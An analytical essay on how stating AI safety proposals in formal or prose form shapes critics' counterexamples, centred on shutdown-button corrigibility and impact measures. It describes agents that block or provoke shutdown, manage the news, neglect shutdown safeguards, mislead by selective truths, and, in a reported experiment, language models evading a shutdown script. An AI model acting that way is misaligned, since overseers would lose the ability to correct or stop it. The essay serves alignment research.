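# How the framing of a safety proposal shapes which counterexamples it attracts

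## What safety proposals are, and what counts as a counterexample to one

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a safety proposal is a scheme for making an AI system behave safely, together with a claim that the scheme works. Researchers write some proposals as definitions, equations and theorems, and others in ordinary prose. Critics answer both kinds with counterexamples. A counterexample is a situation where the system follows the proposal and the result is still unsafe, or where the system is so restricted that it is useless.

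The way a safety proposal is stated may affect which counterexamples people raise against it. An equation may attract far-fetched exploits that a prose version of the same idea would not. But this may be only because nobody can derive anything from the prose, so its flaws stay hidden until someone builds the system.

### One instruction in two forms

Take the instruction "do not change the world more than you must". Most people would know roughly what to do with it. Someone with orders to paint a car pink would not go on to paint the street. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the same wish as an equation:

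U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on its task, such as curing cancer or filtering spam. R measures how much the AI has changed the world, compared with a world in which it was never switched on. The AI tries to maximize U, and μ sets how heavily R counts against u.

A critic can test this equation with numbers before anyone has settled what R is. Suppose u counts paperclips without limit and μ is 1. An AI that seizes the world's steel, changes the world by a million units and makes a billion paperclips scores 999 million. An AI that makes a thousand paperclips and changes the world by one unit scores 999. The equation therefore ranks seizing the steel far higher. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by capping u. If u can never exceed 1 and doing nothing scores zero, any plan with a penalty above 1 scores worse than doing nothing, however many paperclips it makes.

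People can also use calculation to defend a proposal against a counterexample. Under an earlier online post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a commenter objected that an AI penalized for its impact would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to keep the world on the course it would have taken anyway. A second commenter was also pessimistic about the proposal but rejected this objection. The AI's task score lies between 0 and 1 and it can always do nothing, so it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The objection therefore fails if someone can find a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for massive nanotechnology but still leaves some useful action worth taking. The two commenters went on to argue about whether tiny physical disturbances would swamp any such penalty, and the second specified a precise measure of the distance between probability distributions so that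 the point could be proved or refuted mathematically.

The exploits become more specific once R is defined. The reference entry *low impact* considers a penalty equal to the distance between the world as the AI leaves it and the world in which the AI did nothing. An AI that cures cancer under this penalty lowers the death rate, which increases the distance. It can then raise its total score by causing as many deaths elsewhere as it prevented, which reduces the distance again.

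The same objection is harder to make against the prose version. Killing people to keep the death rate steady is obviously a change to the world, and the proposer can reply that no sane reader would think otherwise. To press the objection, a critic has to settle what counts as a change, what the world is being compared with, and how much the word "must" permits, and the proposer can deny having meant each reading the critic offers.

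Here, a "formal statement" of a proposal consists of definitions, formulas, an algorithm or a theorem from which a reader can derive the proposal's consequences. A "prose statement" is in ordinary language, and the reader must interpret its key words. Symbols alone don't make a proposal formal. The reference entry *unbounded analysis* describes an imaginary philosopher of chess who writes a Greek letter for the "ideal goodness" of a move but never specifies how to compute it. The resulting paper looks mathematical, but a programmer could not write a working chess program from it. Many proposals fall between formal and prose. The equation above does until R is defined, because a critic can show that u needs a ceiling but not what the AI would do about cancer.

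### The idealized agent

The quantity U above is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. An agent rarely knows which outcome will follow from an action, so it calculates the action's expected value by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results. An action with a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 0 has an expected value of 9, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to give 8. The idealized agent in this literature chooses the available action with the highest expected value. Anything the function leaves out has no effect on the choice, and a difference in the tenth decimal place is enough to decide it.

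The usual argument for modeling a machine as an expected utility maximizer appeals to coherence theorems, which John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, sketched in episode 15 of the AXRP podcast (2022). The theorems imply that if a system makes trades and nobody can pump money out of it, it acts as an expected utility maximizer. Wentworth then pointed out that nobody can pump money out of an ideal financial market either, but economists have a result that such a market need not behave like any single agent. So there is good reason to model a capable AI system as a maximizer, though some capable systems may not fit the model.

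Critics usually make the agent extremely powerful as well, partly because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody tries hard to raise it. Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they switched to total weight, it made lumps of steel. Each measure seems reasonable until a factory tries to maximize it. Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) suggests testing proposals by considering what would happen if the AI actually maximized what it is optimizing for.

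In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky supposes that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it wants. If the design would then do harm, he counts that as a bug, however unlikely the supposition. He compares it to a bug in a rocket's code that would cause a crash during a rare alignment of four planets. NASA would fix the code even if the alignment were a century away.

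Assuming unlimited computing power also makes the problem easier to state. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess by searching every legal continuation, which no real computer could do, and no machine beat the world champion until 47 years later. From this, *unbounded analysis* concludes that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. The entry also says that Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, first made it possible to state exactly that an agent's goals differ from ours.

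Nobody can run a program that needs an impossible computer, so errors that a test run would expose can go unnoticed. Garrabrant concedes that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and that developers may have to rely on systems without it and take care not to push them too far. An exploit that requires the AI to spread across galaxies is good evidence about the utility function but weaker evidence about near-term products.

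Some formulas do hold up under pressure. Wentworth's example is a device that might leak secrets by radio. If engineers ensure only that the radio signal has zero correlation with the secret, an adversary can still extract information by using subtler statistics. Ensuring zero mutual information, a stricter condition, prevents this because the signal then carries no information about the secret.

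### The proposals

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept, and not undermine, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 and, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) recounts, showed how hard it is to write a utility function that produces this disposition. Later versions range from short verbal conditions to formal mathematics. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in given circumstances. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents ranked utility functions and a theorem.

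An impact measure is a penalty, like R in the equation above, meant to stop an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews attainable utility preservation (AUP) among other measures. AUP penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of goals, so it penalizes both gaining power and losing options.

Debate is a training scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. It is meant to let the judge supervise systems more capable than itself by having each system expose the other's false claims.

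In reward modeling, developers train a model on human judgments of an AI system's behavior, then use that model's scores to train the system. The risk is reward hacking, where the system gets high scores while doing worse at what its developers intended.

Companies that build language models also write behavior specifications, which describe in ordinary language how a model should act. Developers may train models on these documents, so their wording can have unusually direct consequences.

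### What a counterexample can hit

A safety proposal can fail by permitting too much or too little. In *Safe impact measure* (2015), Yudkowsky asks for a measure that avoids both failures. It should have no edge cases in which a "low impact" action destroys a lot of value, and it should not raise so many false alarms that no strategy passes. An AI that sits still forever meets the first requirement but is useless.

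Suppose a library tries to keep visitors quiet by fining them whenever a meter at the front desk reads above 50 decibels. Some teenagers shout in the back stacks, where the meter barely registers them. This is a *counterexample to the formula*: it shows that this rule fails, but leaves open whether fining people for noise is a sound idea, since the library could buy more meters.

A building manager calculates that an elevator is safe with eight passengers, because eight people at 75 kilograms each weigh 600 kilograms and the elevator can carry 800. Then eight rugby players at 110 kilograms each step in, and the load is 880 kilograms. The manager's multiplication was correct, but it assumed a weight that was wrong for these passengers. They are a *counterexample to an assumption*, meaning a real case in which a premise is false even though the derivation is valid.

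A *counterexample to the idea* defeats every reasonable way of making a proposal precise. Suppose a shop owner worried about theft asks each cashier to count their own till and report any shortfall. A dishonest cashier can take twenty dollars and report that nothing is missing. Requiring hourly counts, or counts to the cent on a signed form, doesn't help, because the only evidence still comes from the person under suspicion.

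A counterexample to the idea is much harder to establish than a counterexample to the formula, since beating three versions of a proposal does not show that a fourth would fail. A formal proposal also gives critics an extra target, even when a prose proposal rests on the same idea and assumptions, because prose contains little that corresponds to a formula. The teenagers could exploit the library's rule because it named a meter and a number. If the library had put up a sign reading "please be quiet", they would have disobeyed it, which nobody would consider a flaw in the sign.

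### Three questions and some confounds

Once we distinguish the targets of counterexamples, the question about form becomes three questions: whether stating a proposal formally attracts more counterexamples, whether it attracts different ones, and whether prose hides flaws.

Formal proposals might attract more objections than prose ones for at least two reasons. Nearly all the extra objections might be to the formula, so writing in prose would mainly avoid objections that a better equation would answer. Or sympathetic readers might fix flaws in a prose proposal as they read, instead of objecting to them. Those flaws would return when an engineer had to turn the prose into a score for training. Counting objections could show whether formal proposals attract more of them, but not which explanation is correct.

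Even a clear difference in the objections would not show that the mathematics caused it, because the readers, for one, may also differ. Most of a proposal's potential critics plausibly won't read a page of expectations and probability distributions, and those who do will be the ones best able to find an exploit. That could raise or lower the number of objections, and it would make the remaining ones more technical whatever the merits of the idea.

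Formal proposals also often come with requests for counterexamples, and such requests tend to attract them whether or not the proposal is formal. *The mathematics of reduced impact* has "help needed" in its title. Alex Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which introduced AUP, lists several strategies that game its own penalty, adds "There are probably more", and ends with a long list of flaws and open questions. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) treats proposing a scheme and breaking it as a cooperative game between researchers.

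The most troublesome confound is the agent each proposal assumes. Formal proposals often assume an optimizer with unlimited computing power and no interest in what anyone meant. Prose proposals often assume a system that is already trying to help and would ask when in doubt. If the two kinds of proposal swapped agents, many of the exploits would swap too, even with the wording and equations unchanged.

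How formal a proposal is does not determine how cooperative an AI it assumes. The Off-Switch Game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, is a formal model of an AI that accepts shutdown because it is unsure what a human wants. As *Corrigibility Transformation* points out, the result depends on the AI already trying to serve that human's utility function, which is about as cooperative as an assumed AI could be. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, by contrast, is written in plain prose and assumes an AI with unlimited power and no good will. The most informative comparisons would present the same idea both formally and in prose, with the same assumptions about the AI.

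## Formulas let critics calculate the exploit: the shutdown button

Corrigibility nearly offers such a comparison, because one idea for a shutdown button exists both as an equation from 2015 and as a story from 2025 about a man walking across London. Most of the objections to the idea predate the story.

### Switching between two goals

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) reduces its subject to a toy problem with three steps. An AI acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts once more. The programmers have written one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that gives a high score for shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the AI shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its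 normal work.

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to apply the work function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if somebody does. Suppose the AI can do work worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance of a press. It can also spend effort on interfering with the button, which lowers the value of its work to 9 points but lets it change the chance of a press to either 10% or 90%. The table gives the AI's expected score for each first action, depending on how many points a shutdown is worth.

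| First action | Work, if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 20 | Shutdown worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 50% | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| Block the button | 9 | 10% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Get the button pressed | 9 | 90% | 2.7 | 18.9 | 9.9 |

The AI blocks the button if a shutdown is worth 2 and gets it pressed if a shutdown is worth 20. In the second case, an AI that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues proved that, whenever an AI can give something up to change the odds of a press, it will do so to make a press less likely if shutdown is worth little enough, and to make one more likely if shutdown is worth enough. It leaves the button alone only when the two branches are worth about the same, as in the last column.

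Fixing the value of shutdown at 10 won't keep it equal to the value of the AI's work for long. If the AI wins a lottery and its work is suddenly worth 50, it will have an incentive to block the button. After a setback, it will have an incentive to get someone to press the button.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong, who was one of the paper's authors, had already proposed adjusting the value of shutdown so that it always matches the value of carrying on. This technique is called utility indifference. In the 2015 version, let N(a) be the work score the AI expects after action a if nobody presses the button, and let S(a) be the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. When somebody presses the button, the AI receives its shutdown score plus a compensating term:

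f(a) = N(a) − S(a)

If the chance of a press is p, the AI's expected score for the action is then:

(1 − p) × N(a) + p × (S(a) + f(a)) = N(a)

The chance of a press no longer affects the AI's score, so the AI won't give up even a fraction of a point to change it. In the example above, leaving the button alone now scores 10 and either kind of interference scores 9.

Unfortunately, the shutdown score S(a) has also dropped out of the total. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose making the machines halt safely at shutdown would lower the work score by 0.01. The careful software then has a work score of 9.99 and a shutdown score of 2, while the careless software has a work score of 10 and a shutdown score of −1,000. The compensating term for the careless software is 1,010, which brings its total to 10 whether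 or not anyone presses the button. So the AI chooses the careless software, and would do so even if its shutdown score were minus a billion. For the same reason, it won't spend any time maintaining a brake that it uses only during shutdown. In *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an AI coordinating drones would let them fall out of the sky if preparing to land them safely took anything away from its normal work.

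N(a), the value of the work *given that nobody presses the button*, creates a separate problem. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the AI could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so N(a) is 10, and the compensating term raises the score for tails to 10 too. The AI therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An AI that can't build an arm might commit itself to doing damage whenever the news is bad, so that its programmers press the button.

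Both exploits would be hard to guess from the sentence "make the AI indifferent to its shutdown button", but a critic with the equation can derive each one in a few lines of algebra.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an exploit of another equation, which always gives the AI's work a weight of 75% and shutdown a weight of 25%, whatever the real chance that the button is pressed. Suppose an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth. The AI commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, then calculates as though this had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. It would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and expect a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a version in which the AI ignores whatever causes the button to be pressed, so it has no reason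 to arrange such coincidences. Arbital's only objection to this version is a suspicion that the AI might end up assigning almost no probability to the world it is actually in.

Most of the people who found these exploits wanted the proposals to work. Armstrong helped write the paper that found exploits in a version of his own idea. His three co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2014), described the problem as "wide-open". Invited objections are therefore a confound here too.

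### Bob walks to Tower Bridge

In 2025 MIRI retold this history in plain English in the online material for a book, and a forum post, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, reprinted it. One reader thought about the puzzle for a few seconds, had an idea that seemed good, and wrote it up after a few minutes of finding no faults in it. Another researcher then suggested looking at Armstrong's old papers. The idea turned out to be very similar to utility indifference, with a known fix for managing the news.

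In the reader's story, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge, where he will get £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice is also walking around London, with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same as before. For example, if he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral when it is pressed, he gets an extra £10 for the ten minutes he will lose. Bob therefore has no reason to steal Alice's button or hide from her.

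Managing the news, one of the old faults, is mostly gone from the story. Suppose Bob earns £100 when the roads are clear and £40 when there is a traffic jam. Under the 2015 equation, he could arrange for someone to press the button whenever there was a jam. The roads would then be clear whenever the button stayed unpressed, so the compensating term would raise his pay to £100 on jammed days too. In the story, the device calculates when the button is pressed and takes the traffic into account, so he still earns £40 on a jammed day.

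This works only if the device knows as much as Bob does. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the problem with a casino game. A blue box contains $100 or nothing, depending on a coin under a cloth, and a red box contains $50. The gambler gets the blue box unless somebody presses a button, in which case he gets the red one. He doesn't care about the button until the attendant lifts the cloth and the coin shows tails. Bob would be in the same position if he saw a jam that the device had missed. To fix this, the story's author suggests having an actuary work out Bob's pay afterwards, knowing everything that happened.

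Bob still fails to prepare for shutdown, as the author points out. He could take a route that is one minute longer but passes close to both places, in case Alice presses the button. He won't, because the device would make up any loss. The author offers this as a sign of how thoroughly indifferent Bob is, and moves on. But this is the construction-site problem from 2015, with a detour in place of the time it takes to make a crane stop safely. Soares and colleagues thought that problem would be harder to fix than the problem of managing the news, because the compensation itself causes it.

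It is less clear whether Bob would look after equipment he needs only if Alice presses the button. Suppose the battery in his receiver is running low. If the device compares only walking times, he could lose money by missing the signal, so he will stop and change the battery. If the device makes up for anything that would lower his pay after a press, a dead receiver costs him nothing and he will keep walking. The story allows either reading, but the equation allows only the second, because S(a) includes the effects of a dead receiver along with everything else, and S(a) cancels.

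One person's few minutes of thought are weak evidence about prose in general. The author also claimed only that the idea solves the narrow problem of switching an AI's goals without giving it a reason to control the switch, which it arguably does. MIRI's version of the problem also requires the AI to keep the switch working and to install it in any robots it builds. The story is also not very informal, since anyone can calculate Bob's pay. But readers have little reason to calculate it, because the worst possible outcome in the story is that a man arrives late at a cathedral.

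### An AI that is unsure what people want

The Off-Switch Game does not use compensation. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the AI waits, and the human knows whether the plan is good and allows it only if it is, the expected value is 6. The AI does better by leaving the human in charge of the switch, because the human's decision depends on information the AI lacks.

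*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows how a programmer's mistake can make an AI ignore an order to shut down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an AI tries to learn what a human wants.) In Carey's game, the AI can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus sign. An AI with this error believes that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky route whatever it learns about θ, even if the human orders it to shut down. The error occurs together with θ = 1 in one game out of twenty, and the human then loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. Since no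 game is worth more than 2, the human expects a net loss whatever instructions they give.

Carey then tried several repairs. If the programmers force the AI to obey the button, it takes a path that avoids the button if one exists. If they reward it with 100 points for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong. Another repair, a simple form of utility indifference, gives the AI the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The AI then goes to the button and lets the human shut it down if avoiding the button would lose it 0.01 points, but stays away if avoiding the button would gain it 0.01 points, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

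This is a counterexample to an assumption of the off-switch game theorem, which still holds for an AI that has the right model of human goals and is unsure only about θ. But people want a shutdown button mainly for when something else has gone wrong, and a wrong model is an obvious example.

Soares and colleagues had made much the same objection in 2015, before the off-switch game existed and without any mathematics. They imagined an AI that tries to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction but is unsure how. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. So critics didn't need a formal model to find the flaw. Carey's model gave them a way to test the repairs, and probably no one would have found the hundredth of a point from the opiate example alone.

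### Thornley's premises

Finding an exploit in one equation doesn't rule out a better equation, so Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* sets out general conditions under which an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. It will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

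The proof needs six premises. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It thinks at least one step ahead. Apart from the consequences, it doesn't care whether it has tried to tamper with the button. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it is also indifferent to shifting probability from one to the other. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. And it would rather have a higher chance of an outcome it prefers.

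An agent might escape this result by having no preference about whether it shuts down. Thornley proved that this is difficult if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it finds between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long run. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that same long run. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other pairings, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

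Developers also can't count on interference requiring more than the agent is willing to give up. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up a small gain now for a larger one later. Suppose it would give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. Thornley showed that such an agent would also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent a shutdown.

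These results cover more agents than those of Soares and colleagues, because Thornley's conditions are weaker than expected utility maximization. To be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, developers must ensure that it violates at least one of the premises. Thornley went through the premises and found none that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate in a way that would keep it safe.

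The natural approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but developers can't tell whether that training has worked. Suppose they penalize an agent every time it blocks a person's path to the button, until it stops. It may now dislike tampering in general or only blocking paths, in which case it might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Thornley has since worked on giving agents incomplete preferences instead.

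### Two proposed repairs

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the single score with five, in strict order of priority. The AI should wait for a human's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes, and only then do its task well. The scores are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for failing at something more important. If waiting is worth 100 points, for example, and the AI could gain at most 90 in total by not waiting, it waits. Nayebi proved that this works in a single round of an off-switch game, and extended the result to many rounds and to AIs that create other AIs. If the AI has learned its five scores only approximately, the chance of a safety failure stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

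In 2018 Carey rejected a fix in which the AI defers to the human whenever it is in a position to be shut down, because this defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. The AI in Nayebi's later single-round theorem similarly waits for permission whenever it can.

The formula for truthfulness also has a counterexample. The AI gets full marks if every sentence it says is true, so it can make several true, reassuring statements and leave out the alarming one. Nayebi does not claim to have eliminated reward hacking, and expects the remaining risk to depend on how well developers train and evaluate the five scores.

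Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* converts almost any goal into a corrigible one. The AI gains the ability to refuse a shutdown or any other update without a penalty, so it has no reason to work to prevent one. Its new score for each action is what the action would have been worth if the AI had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. In Hudson's example, an AI has to cross a grid to reach a target. On the way it passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If going straight to the target and refusing is worth 10, and going to the button first is worth 9, then a bonus of 1 for accepting raises the scores to 11 and 10. The AI therefore goes straight to the target and shuts down if it receives a request. Since it tries to maximize only its score for the current action, it has no reason to protect its future scores.

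Hudson proved that the transformation does not reduce performance, and found that it worked in small grid worlds. Putting a version of it in a language model's prompt also made the model much less likely to disguise its reasoning from a monitor that could have it shut down.

Carey's hundredth of a point can still change the outcome here. Suppose that disabling the shutdown requests *gains* the AI 0.01 because it can use the parts. The detour then scores 11.01, and the AI takes it. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the method doesn't discourage interference that leaves the AI's score unchanged, and advises developers to make sure that interference always lowers the score. An AI that dismantles the button for parts may even meet Hudson's definition of corrigibility, since it isn't trying to avoid updates, though its developers would still lose the button.

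### Does the arithmetic apply to real systems?

Many of these exploits depend on an agent that will rearrange the world for a hundredth of a point of utility. A common objection is that they are facts about expected utility maximizers, from which we can learn little about the systems companies build. In the discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Jan Kulveit argued that the axioms behind expected utility don't describe humans, corporations or language models well, partly because they ignore the resources that computation uses. Another commenter thought that justifying MIRI's confidence would take something like twenty papers in the style of *Corrigibility*, each weakening the assumptions in a different way. Paul Christiano and Max Harms, among others, have tried to describe corrigibility in words.

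MIRI had heard this objection before, and complained that people looked at its puzzles and concluded, "They expect AI to be simple and mathematical". It thinks that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people correct it, a simple version should turn up in toy models. MIRI ran workshops for mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, and nobody had a really good idea. It added that real-world complications don't make the problem any easier.

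This is a good answer to the claim that toy models are useless, but a weaker one to the claim that this toy model is harder than reality. Real systems may well be too imprecise to respond to a difference of a hundredth of a point, in which case a real-world complication does make one problem easier. Managing the news also requires an unusual kind of reasoning, and Soares and colleagues thought that treating hypothetical choices differently might fix it. But a system needs no cleverness to neglect its brakes. If its score never depends on them, it has no reason to maintain them, however imprecise it is.

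The experiments on language models are hard to interpret. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses in detail a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the figure fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later got three leading models to comply every time by explaining exactly how to do so.

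That suggests the models were confused about their instructions and hadn't calculated that they would score more by staying on. But an employee of Palisade Research, the group behind the original experiment, replied in the same forum discussion that confusion doesn't fully explain the resistance. Some models had resisted despite very explicit instructions, and moving the instructions from the user's prompt to the developer's made resistance more common. The models date from 2025 and had little at stake, so they are weak evidence for either side about more capable agents.

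Thornley's theorems make the dispute easier to settle, because a critic has to say which premises language models violate. Objecting that the models aren't expected utility maximizers is no longer enough, since the theorems don't require them to be.

### Missing premises and stated ones

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes informal and formal arguments that an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe will be hard to shut down. The best-known informal argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so almost any AI will resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that an AI may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would badly set back many other goals. The argument therefore needs further premises about which goals the AI has and how much weight it gives them. Its defenders haven't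 stated these premises, so Thorstad has to write them out before objecting that nobody has supported them.

The theorems let Thorstad target a specific premise, Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to shut down, and compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but once its owner tells it to drop it, the dog would rather do that. An AI that cares about human wishes might likewise change its preference when asked to shut down. It could also take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous.

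Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar had proved a different theorem, about agents in situations they never met in training. They assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform perfectly in training. Some of these reward functions favor shutting down in a new situation. If the AI cares enough about the future, such a function can be made to favor staying on by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for another new state that the AI can keep returning to. The altered function fits the training equally well. When many such states are available, far more reward functions favor staying on than shutting down. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake merely because they have never seen one before, and he thinks that modern AI systems generalize in a similar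 way.

Both replies are counterexamples to an assumption, which gives the other side something definite to answer. Thornley had already defended the premise about tampering by arguing that developers couldn't be confident of training an AI to have a strong, general aversion to it. Thorstad thinks this defense assumes that the AI would otherwise ignore desperate requests to stop. People who disagree about the dog at least know which premise they disagree about, whereas someone defending the informal argument can always reply that they had different goals in mind.

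Thorstad also uses a formula to attack one of the remedies. Following Thornley's idea of giving up completeness, Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they wouldn't favor longer or shorter runs. The agents collect coins in a small grid world, where they can press a button to delay their shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness by comparing the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that chooses between the two lengths at random and picks up every coin it can gets a perfect score for usefulness, but it collects 50.5 coins on average when it could have collected 100 every time. Thorstad can make the loss as large as he likes by adding more coins to the long run.

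## Prose leaves gaps for the reader to fill: corrigibility in words

In the shutdown-button theorems, the AI has goals of its own, and developers have to stop it from interfering with the button. In 2017 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in ordinary prose that developers could avoid this problem by giving the AI the goal of acting on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include being able to correct it. If the overseer pressed the off button, the AI would turn off because the overseer wanted it to, so it wouldn't need the compensation that utility indifference provides.

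### Christiano's basin

Christiano called an AI "benign" if it acts in accordance with people's preferences. A benign AI is corrigible almost by definition, because if its overseer is unhappy with how corrigible it is, it must have misunderstood what the overseer wants. If a critic objects that a benign AI might deceive its overseer, Christiano can reply that such an AI is making a mistake, and the critic then has to show that the mistake is likely. He thought it was unlikely, since predicting that an overseer would object to a deceptive plan should be much easier than devising the plan.

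Christiano also argued that a corrigible AI would help to correct its own remaining errors. Suppose a household robot wrongly believes that its owner hates garlic. If the robot wants garlic-free meals, it will build a successor that wants them too. If it wants whatever its owner wants, it knows that the owner would prefer a successor without such mistakes, even though it can't yet tell what its mistakes are. Christiano therefore compared corrigibility to a broad basin, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. Developers would only have to get an AI into the basin. He conceded that his account was "not at all formal" and that some small changes to a mind would still push it out. The picture caught on, and *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* later asked whether human values have a basin too.

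Only a few of the objections gave an example of a failure. One commenter imagined a series of changes to the world that ends with everyone turned into paperclips, even though the overseer would prefer each state to the one before it. The commenter didn't say what the changes would be. Another critic told a story about an AI that helps a person, S, but resolves to make a single exception if S ever tries to hurt B. The AI sees no harm in this because a future S who did that would hardly be the S it cares about, but it is no longer corrigible. The critic admitted that the story was made up and treated the AI like a human, and said the same seemed true of the argument for the basin.

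More of the critics asked why they should believe the basin exists. One argued that an AI has an enormous number of adjustable parts and has to be stable against changes to every one, which sounds less likely with each part added. Someone replied that training changes these parts together, in relatively few combinations, so the conditions aren't independent. Another commenter couldn't see why training an AI on approved answers would give it corrigible motives, when it might learn to produce those answers for some other reason.

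Other questions were about what the word covers. One was whether a corrigible AI can make a binding promise to another AI if people can always overrule it. Christiano thought people could make the commitment first, by some other means, and then delegate to a corrigible AI. An AI that enforced a treaty between two parties couldn't be corrigible to either of them, but it might be corrigible to a court.

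According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that nobody should rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for people to formalize and check. An AI might follow a principle that made it seem corrigible while it was weaker than a human, then draw an extreme conclusion from that principle once it was smarter. Christiano replied that the AI wouldn't consult a principle, because corrigibility would be part of how it reasoned. They were imagining different kinds of AI, and the prose account didn't settle which was right.

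### Principles on request

Five years later, Yudkowsky was about to publish principles of corrigibility in a collaborative online novel. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), he challenged readers to write a better list first. He wanted principles that engineers could build into a limited AI so it would carry out one task without destroying the world. Many readers posted lists, often after an hour or two of work.

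Some of the principles attracted exploits as strange as any in the literature on utility functions. One reader suggested an AI that ultimately wants not to exist and can achieve this most simply by finishing its task. Another objected that a powerful AI would find a quicker way to make sure nobody ever rebuilt it, perhaps by destroying the universe. A third had taken the same sentence to describe a good teacher, who aims to become unnecessary but doesn't do so by dying in the first lesson.

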